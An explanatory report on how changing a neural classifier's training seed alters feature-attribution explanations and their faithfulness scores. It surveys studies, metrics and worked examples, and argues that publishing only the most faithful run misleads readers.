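# How a classifier's training seed changes its explanations, and why reporting only the most faithful run misleads

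## Seeds, explanations and faithfulness scores

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, or film reviews into positive and negative. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. A trained network outputs a category without giving reasons. Explanation methods are meant to supply the reasons, for instance by marking the words of a review that drove the prediction. These explanations can misrepresent how the network reached its prediction, and researchers use faithfulness scores to estimate how inaccurate they are.

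Training a classifier usually begins with random weights and shuffles the examples. Both depend on a pseudo-random number generator, which is initialized with an integer called the seed. With another seed, the same code and data produce a different network, often just as accurate. Its explanations may differ, as *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reported early on, and so may its faithfulness score. If a researcher trains ten networks and publishes only the best faithfulness score, a reader who repeats the experiment once should not expect to match it.

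*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2023) points out that nothing distinguishes the randomness of one seed from that of another, so the only way to find a good seed is to try them one by one.

### Where chance enters

An experiment on explanations passes through four stages, and chance plays a part in each.

| Stage | What chance decides |
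|---|---|
| Data | which examples land in the training set and which in the test set |
| Classifier | starting weights, order of the examples, dropout (switching off random units during training), random alterations of the training inputs |
| Explainer | which altered copies of an input the method tries, what noise it adds |
| Score | which test inputs the researcher explains, and in some scores which perturbations to apply |

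In this report, a run consists of training a classifier, explaining it and scoring the explanations. The classifier seed fixes the random choices made in training. The explainer seed fixes the random choices made by the explanation method, and changing it does not change the classifier.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much each source of randomness in training changed the results on five tasks, redrawing each source 200 times while holding the others fixed. Redrawing the data changed the results most. Varying the starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as varying the order of the examples. The team also made 200 runs with every seed fixed to measure numerical noise, which arises because parallel hardware can round sums differently from one run to the next. The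 study measured only how well the networks predict, so it does not show how much each source changes an explanation.

A classifier's seed controls different things depending on how the network was trained. If the network was trained from scratch, the seed sets every starting weight. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) used separate seeds for starting weights, data order and image alterations. With 64 passes through the training data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160% when all three varied and 0.158% when only the starting weights did. With 4 passes, the figures were 0.45% and 0.38%. The variation from the three sources is therefore not additive, and fixing two of the three seeds in a long training run removes almost none of it.

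Researchers usually build a language classifier from a network that has already been trained on a large body of text. They add a small output layer, the classification head, and continue training on the task at hand, which is called fine-tuning. The seed sets only the head's starting weights, a tiny share of the total. In the models that Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned for *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, which were versions of Google's widely used text network BERT, the head held 2,048 of 340 million weights, or 0.0006%. They paired each of 25 seeds for the head with each of 25 seeds for the data order, giving 625 runs on each of three smaller tasks. On a paraphrase task, the results, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.061 across all runs. The standard deviation was still 0.058 on average among runs with the same starting weights in the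 head, and 0.059 among runs with the same data order. Some of that spread comes from failed runs that did little better than guessing the most common label.

Pre-training has a seed too, but fine-tuning studies almost never vary it because pre-training takes so much computation. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated BERT's pre-training 25 times, each taking about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. "We changed the seed" can therefore mean that researchers trained the whole network from scratch, or that they started from the same pre-trained network and added a new classification head.

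LIME is the standard example of an explainer whose own seed affects its results. It makes many randomly altered copies of an input, records the classifier's output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. *S-LIME* (2021) applied LIME 100 times to a single test point, using the same random forest of 500 decision trees trained on breast cancer data each time, and found that the list of the five most important features was unstable. *SAM* (2020) found the same kind of instability in LIME's heatmaps for images. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures the instability as the average correlation between the importance rankings from every pair of repeated applications. Using more altered copies makes LIME more stable but doesn't reduce the variation caused by the classifier seed. For methods that only compute a gradient (how the output responds to a tiny change in each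 feature), the explainer seed has no effect.

### Four kinds of explanation

Take a review that consists of five words, "a funny and moving film", and a classifier that labels it positive.

A feature attribution gives each feature of the input a number for its importance. For the input "a funny and moving film", the numbers might be 0.01 for "a", 0.40 for "funny", 0.02 for "and", 0.35 for "moving" and 0.05 for "film". LIME, gradient methods and KernelSHAP all produce attributions. KernelSHAP estimates each word's contribution from many random subsets of the words.

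A selected rationale is a subset of the input words with no scores attached, such as "funny" and "moving". A researcher can make one from an attribution by keeping the top few words. The classifier can also select the words itself, as in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), which trained a selector and a predictor together. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes how this works. The selector gives each word a probability and uses it to decide at random whether to keep the word, and the predictor uses only the words that were kept. Because the two parts are trained together, one seed governs both, and the classifier and explainer no longer have separate seeds.

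A subgraph, meaning some of a graph's nodes and links, can explain a graph classifier's prediction. If the input is a molecule and the label is "toxic", the explanation could be three atoms and the bonds between them. *GNNExplainer* (2019) looks for the subgraph and the node properties that most influence a trained network's prediction. To do this, it learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each link. Other methods surveyed in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) train a second network to pick the links or run a randomised tree search.

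Extracted rules describe the classifier's behaviour over many inputs at once. An example is "if the review contains 'dull' or 'boring', output negative, otherwise positive". A rule list or small decision tree like this is itself a classifier, which makes it easy to score.

### Scoring faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Nobody can observe that process directly in a large network, so faithfulness scores test what should follow if the explanation is right. For example, if "funny" and "moving" drove the prediction, deleting them should change it.

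Write $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to input $x$, and $s(x)$ for the probability it assigns to that label. When words disappear, $s$ still refers to the original label. $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked words out of $L$. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, remove words from the top of the ranking downwards until the label flips, and record the share removed:

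$$\text{share removed} = \frac{1}{L}\min\{k : f(x \setminus S_k) \neq f(x)\}$$

Lower scores are better. For one BERT classifier of film-review sentences, the average score was 22% with KernelSHAP's ranking and 61% with a random ranking. If a network outputs the same label for every input, every explanation scores 100%, and Zafar and colleagues saw almost exactly this result with one untrained network.

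DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced a pair of probability scores in *ERASER*, a benchmark of texts in which people have marked the evidence. For a rationale $R$:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \setminus R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the rationale is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better. To score an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues treat its top-ranked words as the rationale. They either use as many words as people marked on average in that dataset or average the score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still applies both scores to large language models, with cutoffs from 10 to 50%.

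For an extracted rule $g$, the score is its rate of agreement with the classifier over $N$ inputs, which the literature calls fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)]$$

A rule that matches the classifier's predictions on 870 of 1,000 reviews has a fidelity of 0.87. Fidelity doesn't depend on the correct labels, so copying the classifier's mistakes raises a rule's score.

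Now the five-word review, with invented probabilities:

| Words the classifier receives | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| a funny and moving film | 0.95 |
| a and moving film | 0.88 |
| a and film | 0.45 |
| funny | 0.90 |
| funny moving | 0.94 |
| a funny and film | 0.85 |
| moving | 0.80 |

The attribution ranks "funny" first and "moving" second. Removing "funny" leaves the label positive, but removing both words lowers the probability below one half and flips the label, so the share removed is 2 out of 5, or 40%. For the rationale made of both words, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01, both very good. If the rationale is only "funny", comprehensiveness falls to 0.07, because "moving" is enough to keep the prediction positive, while sufficiency is still a respectable 0.05. The scores differ only because the rationale was cut at a different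 point, since the classifier and the attribution are the same in both cases.

The scores can also rank the same rationales in opposite orders. As a one-word rationale, "moving" has a comprehensiveness of 0.10 and a sufficiency of 0.15. It beats "funny" on comprehensiveness but loses on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a measure called infidelity. It attributes them to the fact that a rationale can mean either that the prediction depends on these words or that these words would be enough to produce it. In a study of seeds, which run is "most faithful" may therefore depend on the score used.

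Faithfulness metrics also differ in what their names mean and in whether a higher score is better. Shanklin and colleagues define infidelity as the average of $(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)])^2$ over random perturbations $I$, which is the squared gap between the change in $s$ that the attribution $\phi$ predicts and the change that occurs. Zafar and colleagues use the same word for the share of words removed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines sufficiency as 1 if the label stays the same when only the top words are kept and 0 otherwise, so higher is better there. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some methods pass one common check by construction, namely whether the attributions sum to the difference between two outputs.

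Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four of these proxies on decision trees. A tree's reasoning is open to inspection, so a good proxy should get a perfect result. The best was 30% off, and they concluded that the proxies are not reliable enough for real use. That may be somewhat harsh, because part of the 30% could come from their reference explanation. It weights each pixel on the tree's decision path by a statistic from training, which need not equal the change in output when the pixel changes.

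### Faithful, plausible, correct

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it should be kept separate from faithfulness, and object that many authors conflate the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation that sounds right but misdescribes the model, which may be worse than no explanation. They argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matches the model would not need the explanation.

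ERASER compared two ways of explaining a single classifier of film reviews, and each scored higher on a different property. Attention weights, which the network computes to combine words, were better than LIME at matching the passages people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129).

Agreement with a known ground truth has the same defect as agreement with people, though it looks more objective. A researcher might build artificial graphs in which a ring of five nodes determines the label, then check whether the explainer finds the ring. But the classifier may have learned to count links instead, if the number of links correlates with the presence of the ring. A perfectly faithful explainer would then point at the links and fail the check. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Oana-Maria Camburu's warning that a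 correct argument for the task is independent of how the model decides. If a paper reports only ground-truth agreement as "explanation quality", a low score for one seed may mean that the explainer failed, or that the network trained with that seed learned something else.

### One classifier, or the method?

A rejected loan applicant needs to know whether an explanation is right about the classifier that scored the application. US law obliges the lender to state its principal reasons, and the only network that matters is that one, whose training seed is already fixed. The explainer's seed still matters, because running LIME again might produce different reasons.

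"Does this method work on classifiers of this kind?" is what a paper on a new explainer normally claims to answer. Sellam and colleagues draw the corresponding line for BERT, between a finding about one trained artifact and a finding about the procedure that produced it. For the procedure they take the average over seeds as the natural summary,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat L(S_j),$$

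where $\hat L(S_j)$ is the result measured with seed $S_j$. They have measures such as accuracy in mind, but a faithfulness score averaged over test inputs fits the formula equally well. Each classifier is then one draw from a population. A high score on a hand-picked draw can be perfectly true of that network and still say little about the next one.

Researchers also dispute whether explanations that differ between seeds count against the explainer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe, without defending it, an assumption behind much of the literature: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models with the same predictions. Bogaert and colleagues cite the objection that different algorithms can arrive at the same answer. One network might call the five-word review positive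 because of "funny" and another because of "moving", and both explanations would be right. They therefore compare only networks whose accuracies do not differ significantly, and only on inputs where the labels agree. Networks that meet both conditions are near-equivalent classifiers, which is a much weaker condition than computing the same function.

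## How much explanations change when only the seed changes

Suppose two near-equivalent classifiers label a film review positive, and an explainer picks the five most important words for each. If the two lists share four words, their agreement is 67% by one common measure but could be zero by another. Researchers have used both kinds of measure, so their figures can't be compared directly.

### Measuring agreement between explanations

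Jaccard similarity compares the tops of two rankings. Researchers often take the top quarter of the words in each ranking, which gives two sets $A$ and $B$, and divide the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In a 20-word review, each set holds five words:

| Words in common | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 100% |
| 4 | 67% |
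| 3 | 43% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 0 | 0% |

A single mismatched word lowers the score by a third. Chance also produces some overlap. If two explanations each pick a random quarter of the words in a long text, they share 1/16 of the words on average and together cover 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16, so their similarity is about 1/7, or 14%. For a 20-word review, the average is slightly higher, at 15%.

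Spearman's rank correlation compares how two explanations rank all the words. It is 1 when the orders are the same, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 for two random rankings. Most words in a long review matter little, so the order of the unimportant words strongly affects the correlation.

With 100 seeds there are 4,950 pairs of networks. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, avoid comparing them all by correlating each explanation with the average of the others:

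$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\rho\left(a_s,\ \bar a_{-s}\right)$$

Here $a_s$ lists the importance of each word for the network with seed $s$, $\bar a_{-s}$ is the average of the other $m-1$ lists, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. Random explanations score about 0. Adding a constant to every word's importance doesn't change the measure, so Bogaert and colleagues also recommend looking at the spread for individual words.

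The stability score is higher than the correlation between two explanations, because averaging cancels much of what is specific to each network. Suppose each of $m$ explanations has variance 1 and every pair has correlation $r$. The covariance between one explanation and the average of the others is then $r$, and the variance of that average is $(1+(m-2)r)/(m-1)$, which approaches $r$ as $m$ grows. The correlation with the average is therefore about $r/\sqrt{r} = \sqrt{r}$. A stability of 0.7 means that two networks' explanations correlate at only about 0.5, and a stability of 0.5 means that they correlate at about 0.25. Bogaert and colleagues describe their shortcut as losing no intuition. That is fair for ranking texts or methods, but the score overstates how well one network's explanation predicts another's.

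Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, take a different approach. They train a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to tell which of two networks an explanation came from. If it is right a fraction $M$ of the time, then

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|,$$

averaged over pairs of networks. Guessing gives $M = 0.5$ and a consistency of 1, while perfect separation gives 0. This measures whether a difference is detectable, which isn't the same as whether it is large. If one network's heatmaps always had a trace more weight on a single corner pixel, the logistic regression could learn to separate the two sets perfectly. Consistency would be 0, and a person would still see identical heatmaps.

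### One encoder, two heads

Zafar and colleagues ran the best-known test on text. They used four datasets (financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews, and biographies to sort by profession) and four pre-trained encoders: BERT, its later variant RoBERTa, and a smaller "distilled" version of each. For each of the 16 combinations, they trained two classifiers with the same settings but different starting weights in the classification head. Both classifiers started with the same encoder weights, and training changed at most the encoder's last two layers, so they shared most of their weights. Each pair gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the test inputs, and the researchers compared explanations only for those inputs.

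They also built a third network, which they called untrained, by keeping the trained classifier's encoder and giving the head random weights. An explanation of the trained classifier should resemble an explanation of another trained classifier more than it resembles an explanation of a network with a random head.

| Explainer | Overlap of two trained networks | Overlap of trained network and random head | Combinations where the two differ by 10 points or less |
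|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% | 7 of 16 |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% | 0 of 16 |

The overlaps are Jaccard similarities of the top quarter of words, averaged over the 16 combinations. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Using the top tenth of words instead of the top quarter barely changed the counts in the last column.

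An overlap of 68% is far above the 14% floor and means that about four words in five match. Overlap can be much lower on individual sentences. One sentence, which both networks labelled positive, calls a film a "deftly wrought suspense yarn". For one network, the plain gradient's top entries were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". For the other, they were "heart", "at", "suspense", "yarn" and the two halves into which the encoder splits "deftly". Only "at" and "yarn" appear in both lists, an overlap of 20%. On another sentence, all five top words matched, though in a different order.

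Zafar and colleagues conclude that the explainers fail the test, citing implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should get identical explanations. But gradients depend only on the function from a network's inputs to its outputs. If the two networks computed the same function, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients would return identical numbers for both, however the weights were arranged. An overlap of 56% therefore shows that the networks compute different functions whose outputs usually fall on the same side of the decision threshold. This is a problem for anyone who presents one network's explanation as the explanation of the task, but it doesn't show that the explainers misdescribed either network.

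### Why KernelSHAP passes the random-head test

The last two columns of the table show a bigger problem for gradient methods. Plain-gradient explanations of a trained classifier are as similar to those of a network with a random head as they are to those of another trained classifier. KernelSHAP explanations are more similar between the two trained classifiers. Zafar and colleagues don't explain this difference, but it may come from how they built the networks.

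By the chain rule, the gradient for word $i$ is a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_{x_i} f = J_i^{\top}\, \nabla h$$

The matrix $J_i$ describes how strongly word $i$ affects the encoder's output, and $\nabla h$ describes how the head responds to that output. The trained classifier and the network with a random head share the same encoder, so $J_i$ is the same for both. Zafar and colleagues rank words by the length of the gradient vector, which discards its direction. A word with a strong influence on the encoder's output will tend to have a long gradient under almost any head, including a random one. Two separately trained classifiers may have less in common than this pair, because training can give them different weights in the last two encoder layers.

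KernelSHAP gives each word a signed value that estimates how much the word raises or lowers the probability of the predicted label. "Moving" might raise the probability of "positive" under the trained classifier but lower it under a random head, which would drop the word from the top of the ranking to the bottom. If this account is right, ranking words by the absolute size of their KernelSHAP values should bring the overlap with the random head back up, but Zafar and colleagues did not try this.

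One combination, RoBERTa on whole film reviews, raises KernelSHAP's average from 25 to 29%. Its overlap with the random head was 85%, while the other fifteen combinations gave between 14 and 45%. As already mentioned, that random head's label almost never changed, so there was little for an explainer to find.

Zafar and colleagues also scored faithfulness on the networks with random heads, using the share of words they had to remove before the label flipped. For BERT on film-review sentences, this was 26% when they removed words in KernelSHAP's order and 49% in random order. They count this as a second failure because they think an explanation of an untrained model shouldn't beat a random one. That seems too strict, since a network with a random head still computes a definite function of the words, and a good explainer should find the words that its output depends on. Their advice to report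 the score on an untrained network next to the score on the trained one is easier to accept, because the raw number means little by itself.

The random heads also show that 14% is too low a baseline for gradient methods, because much of the overlap comes from the encoder the networks share rather than from what they learned about the task.

### From one pair of networks to hundreds

Zafar and colleagues' 2021 results come from a single pair of trained networks per combination, so any one figure could be due to chance. Later studies used more seeds.

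Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, repeated the comparison with ten of the MultiBERTs, which are BERT models pre-trained with different seeds. The whole network therefore differed between models, including the encoder. They fine-tuned all ten on film-review sentences and compared the explanations from all 45 pairs by Jaccard similarity and rank correlation. Explanations again varied between seeds, and how much they varied depended on the explainer. Their own method, ALTI, was the most stable. In each layer, ALTI estimates how much every word contributes to every position by measuring how close the word's transformed vector is to the layer's output. It then multiplies these contributions through the layers. ALTI also had better comprehensiveness and sufficiency than the gradient methods, so by those measures it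 was more faithful as well as more stable.

However, ALTI stops at the last encoder layer. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores the classification head and can't give separate explanations for different labels. It would therefore produce the same explanation for a trained classifier and for the same network with a random head, an overlap of 100% and the worst possible result on Zafar and colleagues' test. An explainer can thus be very stable because it leaves out part of what the seed changes.

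In 2023, Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa, with 200 different seeds to separate news articles from opinion pieces. Accuracy ranged from 93.1 to 96.6%, and the 100 most accurate networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. Researchers call such a group of similarly accurate models a Rashomon set. Bogaert and colleagues explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the words. LRP involves no random choices, so every difference between explanations came from the classifier seed.

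The team compared the networks' explanations of two short news texts. Across all 200 networks, the correlation between individual networks' explanations was 0.15 for the first text and 0.39 for the second. Correlations with the average would be roughly 0.39 and 0.62. Among the 50 networks with the closest accuracies, all between 95.3 and 95.6%, the correlations between individual networks were no higher, at 0.12 and 0.34. A practitioner who filters candidate networks by accuracy should therefore not expect the remaining ones to have similar explanations.

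An article about a parliamentary motion shows what such low correlations look like. Three networks trained with different seeds all correctly labelled it as news. For two of them, LRP gave the most weight to punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses. For the third, it highlighted nouns for political actors, such as "parties", "government" and "the European Union". A reader who saw only one of these explanations would probably conclude that the classifier detects writing style if it came from either of the first two networks, or political vocabulary if it came from the third.

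Two texts are too few to show how common such cases are. The group later plotted the explanations of 100 networks and saw no clear clusters that a researcher could report as separate types.

### Context, class and task

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, studied what makes explanations more or less stable. For each dataset, they fine-tuned 200 networks with different seeds, kept a subset that were nearly equivalent, and measured how strongly the LRP explanations correlated with their average. Their first two experiments used artificial ten-word sentences so they could know which word determined the label.

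In the first experiment, every sentence in one class contained the name "John" and every sentence in the other contained "James", with nothing else to tell them apart. All the networks reached 100% accuracy, and their explanations were almost identical, with nearly all the weight on the name. Shuffling the words of each sentence before training made the explanations slightly less stable, and this drop was statistically significant for all but one of the 80 texts.

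This result qualifies the older studies by showing that changing the seed does not always change the explanation, even in a network with more than a hundred million weights. When a single word determines the label, 100 networks trained with different seeds can all detect that word.

In the second experiment, a random word replaced "James", so a network could only tell the classes apart by whether "John" was present. LRP can only give weight to words in the text, so it had no name to mark in texts without "John". Stability for those texts fell to around 0.7, significantly lower than for texts with "John".

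A stability of 0.7 is less impressive than it might look, because almost no word in these texts carried information about the label. The explanations tended to put weight on the first and last words and on the words around the replacement. A random word in place of a name may itself be a small clue, but the beginning and end of a sentence are not. So explanations from different seeds can correlate fairly well for reasons unrelated to the task, much as gradient explanations overlapped with those of a random head. For these networks, the realistic floor for the correlation is well above 0.

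The third experiment used real texts. In one task, the networks separated astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts with 99.8% accuracy. The other was the French news and opinion task, where accuracy was about 96%. The choice of task affected the stability of explanations more than class or word order did. Loncour and colleagues suspect that the abstracts are easier to explain consistently because the two fields use distinctive vocabulary, whereas opinion writing depends more on relations between words. This explanation fits the first experiment, but the tasks also differ in language, text length and pre-trained network, and any of these could account for part of the gap.

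### Images and chest X-rays

In 2022, Watson and colleagues trained several network architectures on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and changed the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate. When only the seed changed, SHAP explanations of single networks had a consistency between 0 and 0.07. The logistic regression nearly always identified which network had produced an explanation. In one set of comparisons between networks with different seeds, it was right 97 to 98% of the time.

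Watson and colleagues also fine-tuned a pre-trained image network to detect edema, a build-up of fluid, in chest X-rays from a public hospital dataset. Consistency across seeds was 0.33 with SHAP and 0.20 with Integrated Gradients. When they overlaid the differences between the explanations on the X-rays, some fell on the heart and lungs and others on the background. They argue that the differences on the organs are troubling because the networks must be using different medical evidence. They also argue that the background differences suggest each network learned its own accidental correlations.

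As the corner-pixel example shows, consistency can be near 0 even when the differences are tiny, so these numbers don't show that explanations of digit classifiers have almost nothing in common. Comparing the digits with the X-rays is also unreliable. The medical networks all started from the same pre-trained weights, which may have left them more alike, and their images were of a different size and kind, which changes how easily the logistic regression can tell the networks' explanations apart. Watson and colleagues do establish that the differences are systematic. Retraining with another seed gives a network whose explanations have a recognisable pattern across many images. If explanations only varied randomly around a common one, a classifier could not identify which network produced them.

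### Human readers also differ

If people who give a text the same label highlight different words, some of the variation between networks' explanations may come from the task itself. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, tested this on ten French news and opinion excerpts. They asked 42 people, 26 of them journalism students, to label each excerpt and highlight the words that decided their label, using three levels of importance. They then fine-tuned CamemBERT with 100 seeds and used LRP to explain how the resulting models classified the same excerpts.

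People agreed with one another more than the networks' explanations did on the single most important word, but the networks' explanations were more alike when all the words were compared. People marked a few long passages and left the rest blank, whereas LRP spread small weights over many words, and those weights were fairly similar from seed to seed. Software often displays only the top few words of an explanation, so its users see the part that depends most on the seed.

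The networks' stability also depended on the type of text. Over all words, it was between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion. The corresponding correlation between pairs of networks was roughly 0.36 to 0.64 for news and 0.16 to 0.25 for opinion. People were slightly more consistent on opinion, probably because loaded verbs and adjectives stand out to readers.

The comparison favours people in one respect, because the ten excerpts were unusually clear to human readers. They came from the 16, out of an original 60, that all the students had labelled the same way. On one opinion excerpt, though, 43 networks predicted "opinion" and 57 predicted "news". Explanations for the "news" predictions highlighted a verb inside a quotation, while those for the "opinion" predictions highlighted part of a French phrase meaning "to be right", which was also the human readers' top choice.

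When Bogaert and colleagues rounded the LRP weights to the annotators' scale of importance, the networks' results moved closer to the human ones. They caution that some of this improvement may come from the rounding itself, which creates ties and hides small differences in rank. Human disagreement can show that some variation is normal for the task, but not that any of the 100 explanations is faithful.

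### Separating the explainer's seed from the classifier's

When a study retrains the classifier and reruns a random explainer, either step can change the explanation. The LRP studies avoid this problem because LRP has no seed, and Zafar and colleagues' figures for the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients avoid it too. But their 67% for SmoothGrad and 65% for KernelSHAP could partly reflect the explainers' own seeds. They did not rerun either method on a fixed network, which would have shown how much of the disagreement comes from the explainer.

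Comparing short and long texts gives a rough check on how much of KernelSHAP's disagreement comes from its own random sampling. Zafar and colleagues had it draw $2L + 2^{11}$ random subsets of a text's $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about 2,100 subsets for an average film-review sentence of 19 words, and about 2,500 for an average full review of 227 words. On full reviews, KernelSHAP estimates twelve times as many values from only about 20% more samples, so its sampling noise should be much worse. Yet the overlap between two trained networks' explanations averaged 65% on full reviews and 64% on sentences, which suggests that most of the disagreement came from the classifiers. This evidence is weak because the full-review classifiers also had five times as much training data, which may have made them more alike and offset the extra noise.

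Explainer noise is less of a concern for Watson and colleagues' results. If SHAP adds the same kind of random error to both networks' explanations, the error can only make it harder for the logistic regression to separate the two sets. That would raise consistency, so explainer noise can't account for the values near zero.

LIME is likely to be more troublesome, since its explanations vary between runs even on a fixed classifier. With an explainer like that, researchers can't interpret a low overlap between two classifiers' explanations unless they also know how much the explanations overlap when the explainer is rerun on the same classifier.

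### Method, task and model family

No explainer is the most stable everywhere. Averaging Zafar and colleagues' overlaps for pairs of trained networks over the four datasets gives:

| Explainer | RoBERTa | BERT | DistilRoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 56% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| SmoothGrad | 61% | 63% | 70% | 74% |
| Integrated Gradients | 40% | 53% | 59% | 74% |
| KernelSHAP | 60% | 65% | 63% | 70% |

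Integrated Gradients is by far the least stable method with RoBERTa, but it is more stable than KernelSHAP with DistilBERT. A paper that tested only one of these encoders could therefore find either method more stable. KernelSHAP's stability varies least across encoders, with a range of 10 points compared with 34 for Integrated Gradients.

Every explainer gave more stable explanations for the distilled encoders, which have fewer layers, than for the full-size versions. Each entry is based on only four pairs of networks, but the pattern holds for both families.

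The overlap also varied by dataset. Averaged over encoders and explainers, it was 59% for financial headlines, 62% for film-review sentences, 65% for full reviews and 71% for biographies. It rose with dataset size, from about 4,800 examples for the headlines to almost 400,000 for the biographies. More training data may make networks with different seeds more alike, but the four datasets also differ in text length, subject and number of classes, so the trend could have another cause.

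Explanations vary much more between seeds when researchers train the whole network than when they freeze the encoder and train only the head. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert compared the two methods on CamemBERT, listing the seven most important words in a 51-word text for each of 100 seeds. Only ten different words appeared across all the lists with frozen encoders, while most of the words in the text appeared in at least one list with full fine-tuning.

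Some older classifiers barely depend on the seed. A support-vector machine, whose training looks for the single best boundary between classes, had a consistency of 0.94 across seeds on the handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 94%, compared with about 99% for the better neural networks. In the 2023 news and opinion study, a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features always converged to the same solution, so it gave the same explanation every time. Its accuracy was 88.9%, compared with at least 93.1% for the CamemBERT networks. Combining neural networks into ensembles helped less. On the digits, an ensemble of ten networks raised consistency to 0.23, and on the X-rays, an ensemble of three had a consistency of 0.37, compared with 0.33 for single networks.

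The text studies all use encoders from the BERT family. CamemBERT has 110 million weights, far fewer than current chatbots, although the two 2026 papers use the term "large language models". Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues note that larger or differently pre-trained networks may rely on other cues and spread importance differently, which could make their explanations more or less sensitive to the seed.

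## Why equally accurate classifiers give different explanations

### Two features that are always equal

Suppose a lender's data contain two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that have the same value for every applicant. They might be monthly and annual salary, rescaled to a common range. Three models each compute a score and approve the loan if the score is positive:

| Model | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
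| A | $x_1$ | (1, 0) |
| B | $x_2$ | (0, 1) |
| C | $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | (0.5, 0.5) |

All three models give every applicant the same score, so no test set from the same source can distinguish them. Their gradients differ, and each gradient exactly describes its own model. Raising $x_1$ alone changes model A's score but not model B's.

A linear model trained by gradient descent shows how the seed leads to one of these models rather than another. Let the score be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and let the correct score be the value that the two features share. Because the features are equal, every training step adds the same amount to both weights. Training therefore brings the sum $w_1 + w_2$ to 1, but the difference $d = w_1 - w_2$ keeps its random starting value. The final weights are

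$$w_1 = \frac{1+d}{2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{1-d}{2}.$$

Starting weights of (0.8, −0.2) lead to model A, (−0.3, 0.7) to model B and (0.1, 0.1) to model C. Starting weights of (2.5, −2.5) lead to final weights of (3, −2). That model predicts just as well, although its gradient for $x_2$ is negative, meaning that a higher $x_2$ lowers the applicant's score.

The faithfulness scores differ too. An applicant with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ has a score of 1 under all three models. Setting the top-ranked feature to 0 lowers that score by 1 under model A but by only 0.5 under model C. Keeping only the top-ranked feature leaves the score unchanged under model A but halves it under model C. Model C therefore does worse on one-feature versions of both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, even though its explanation is as accurate as model A's. A researcher who trained several such models and kept the one with the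 best faithfulness score would end up with one that happened to concentrate its weight on a single feature.

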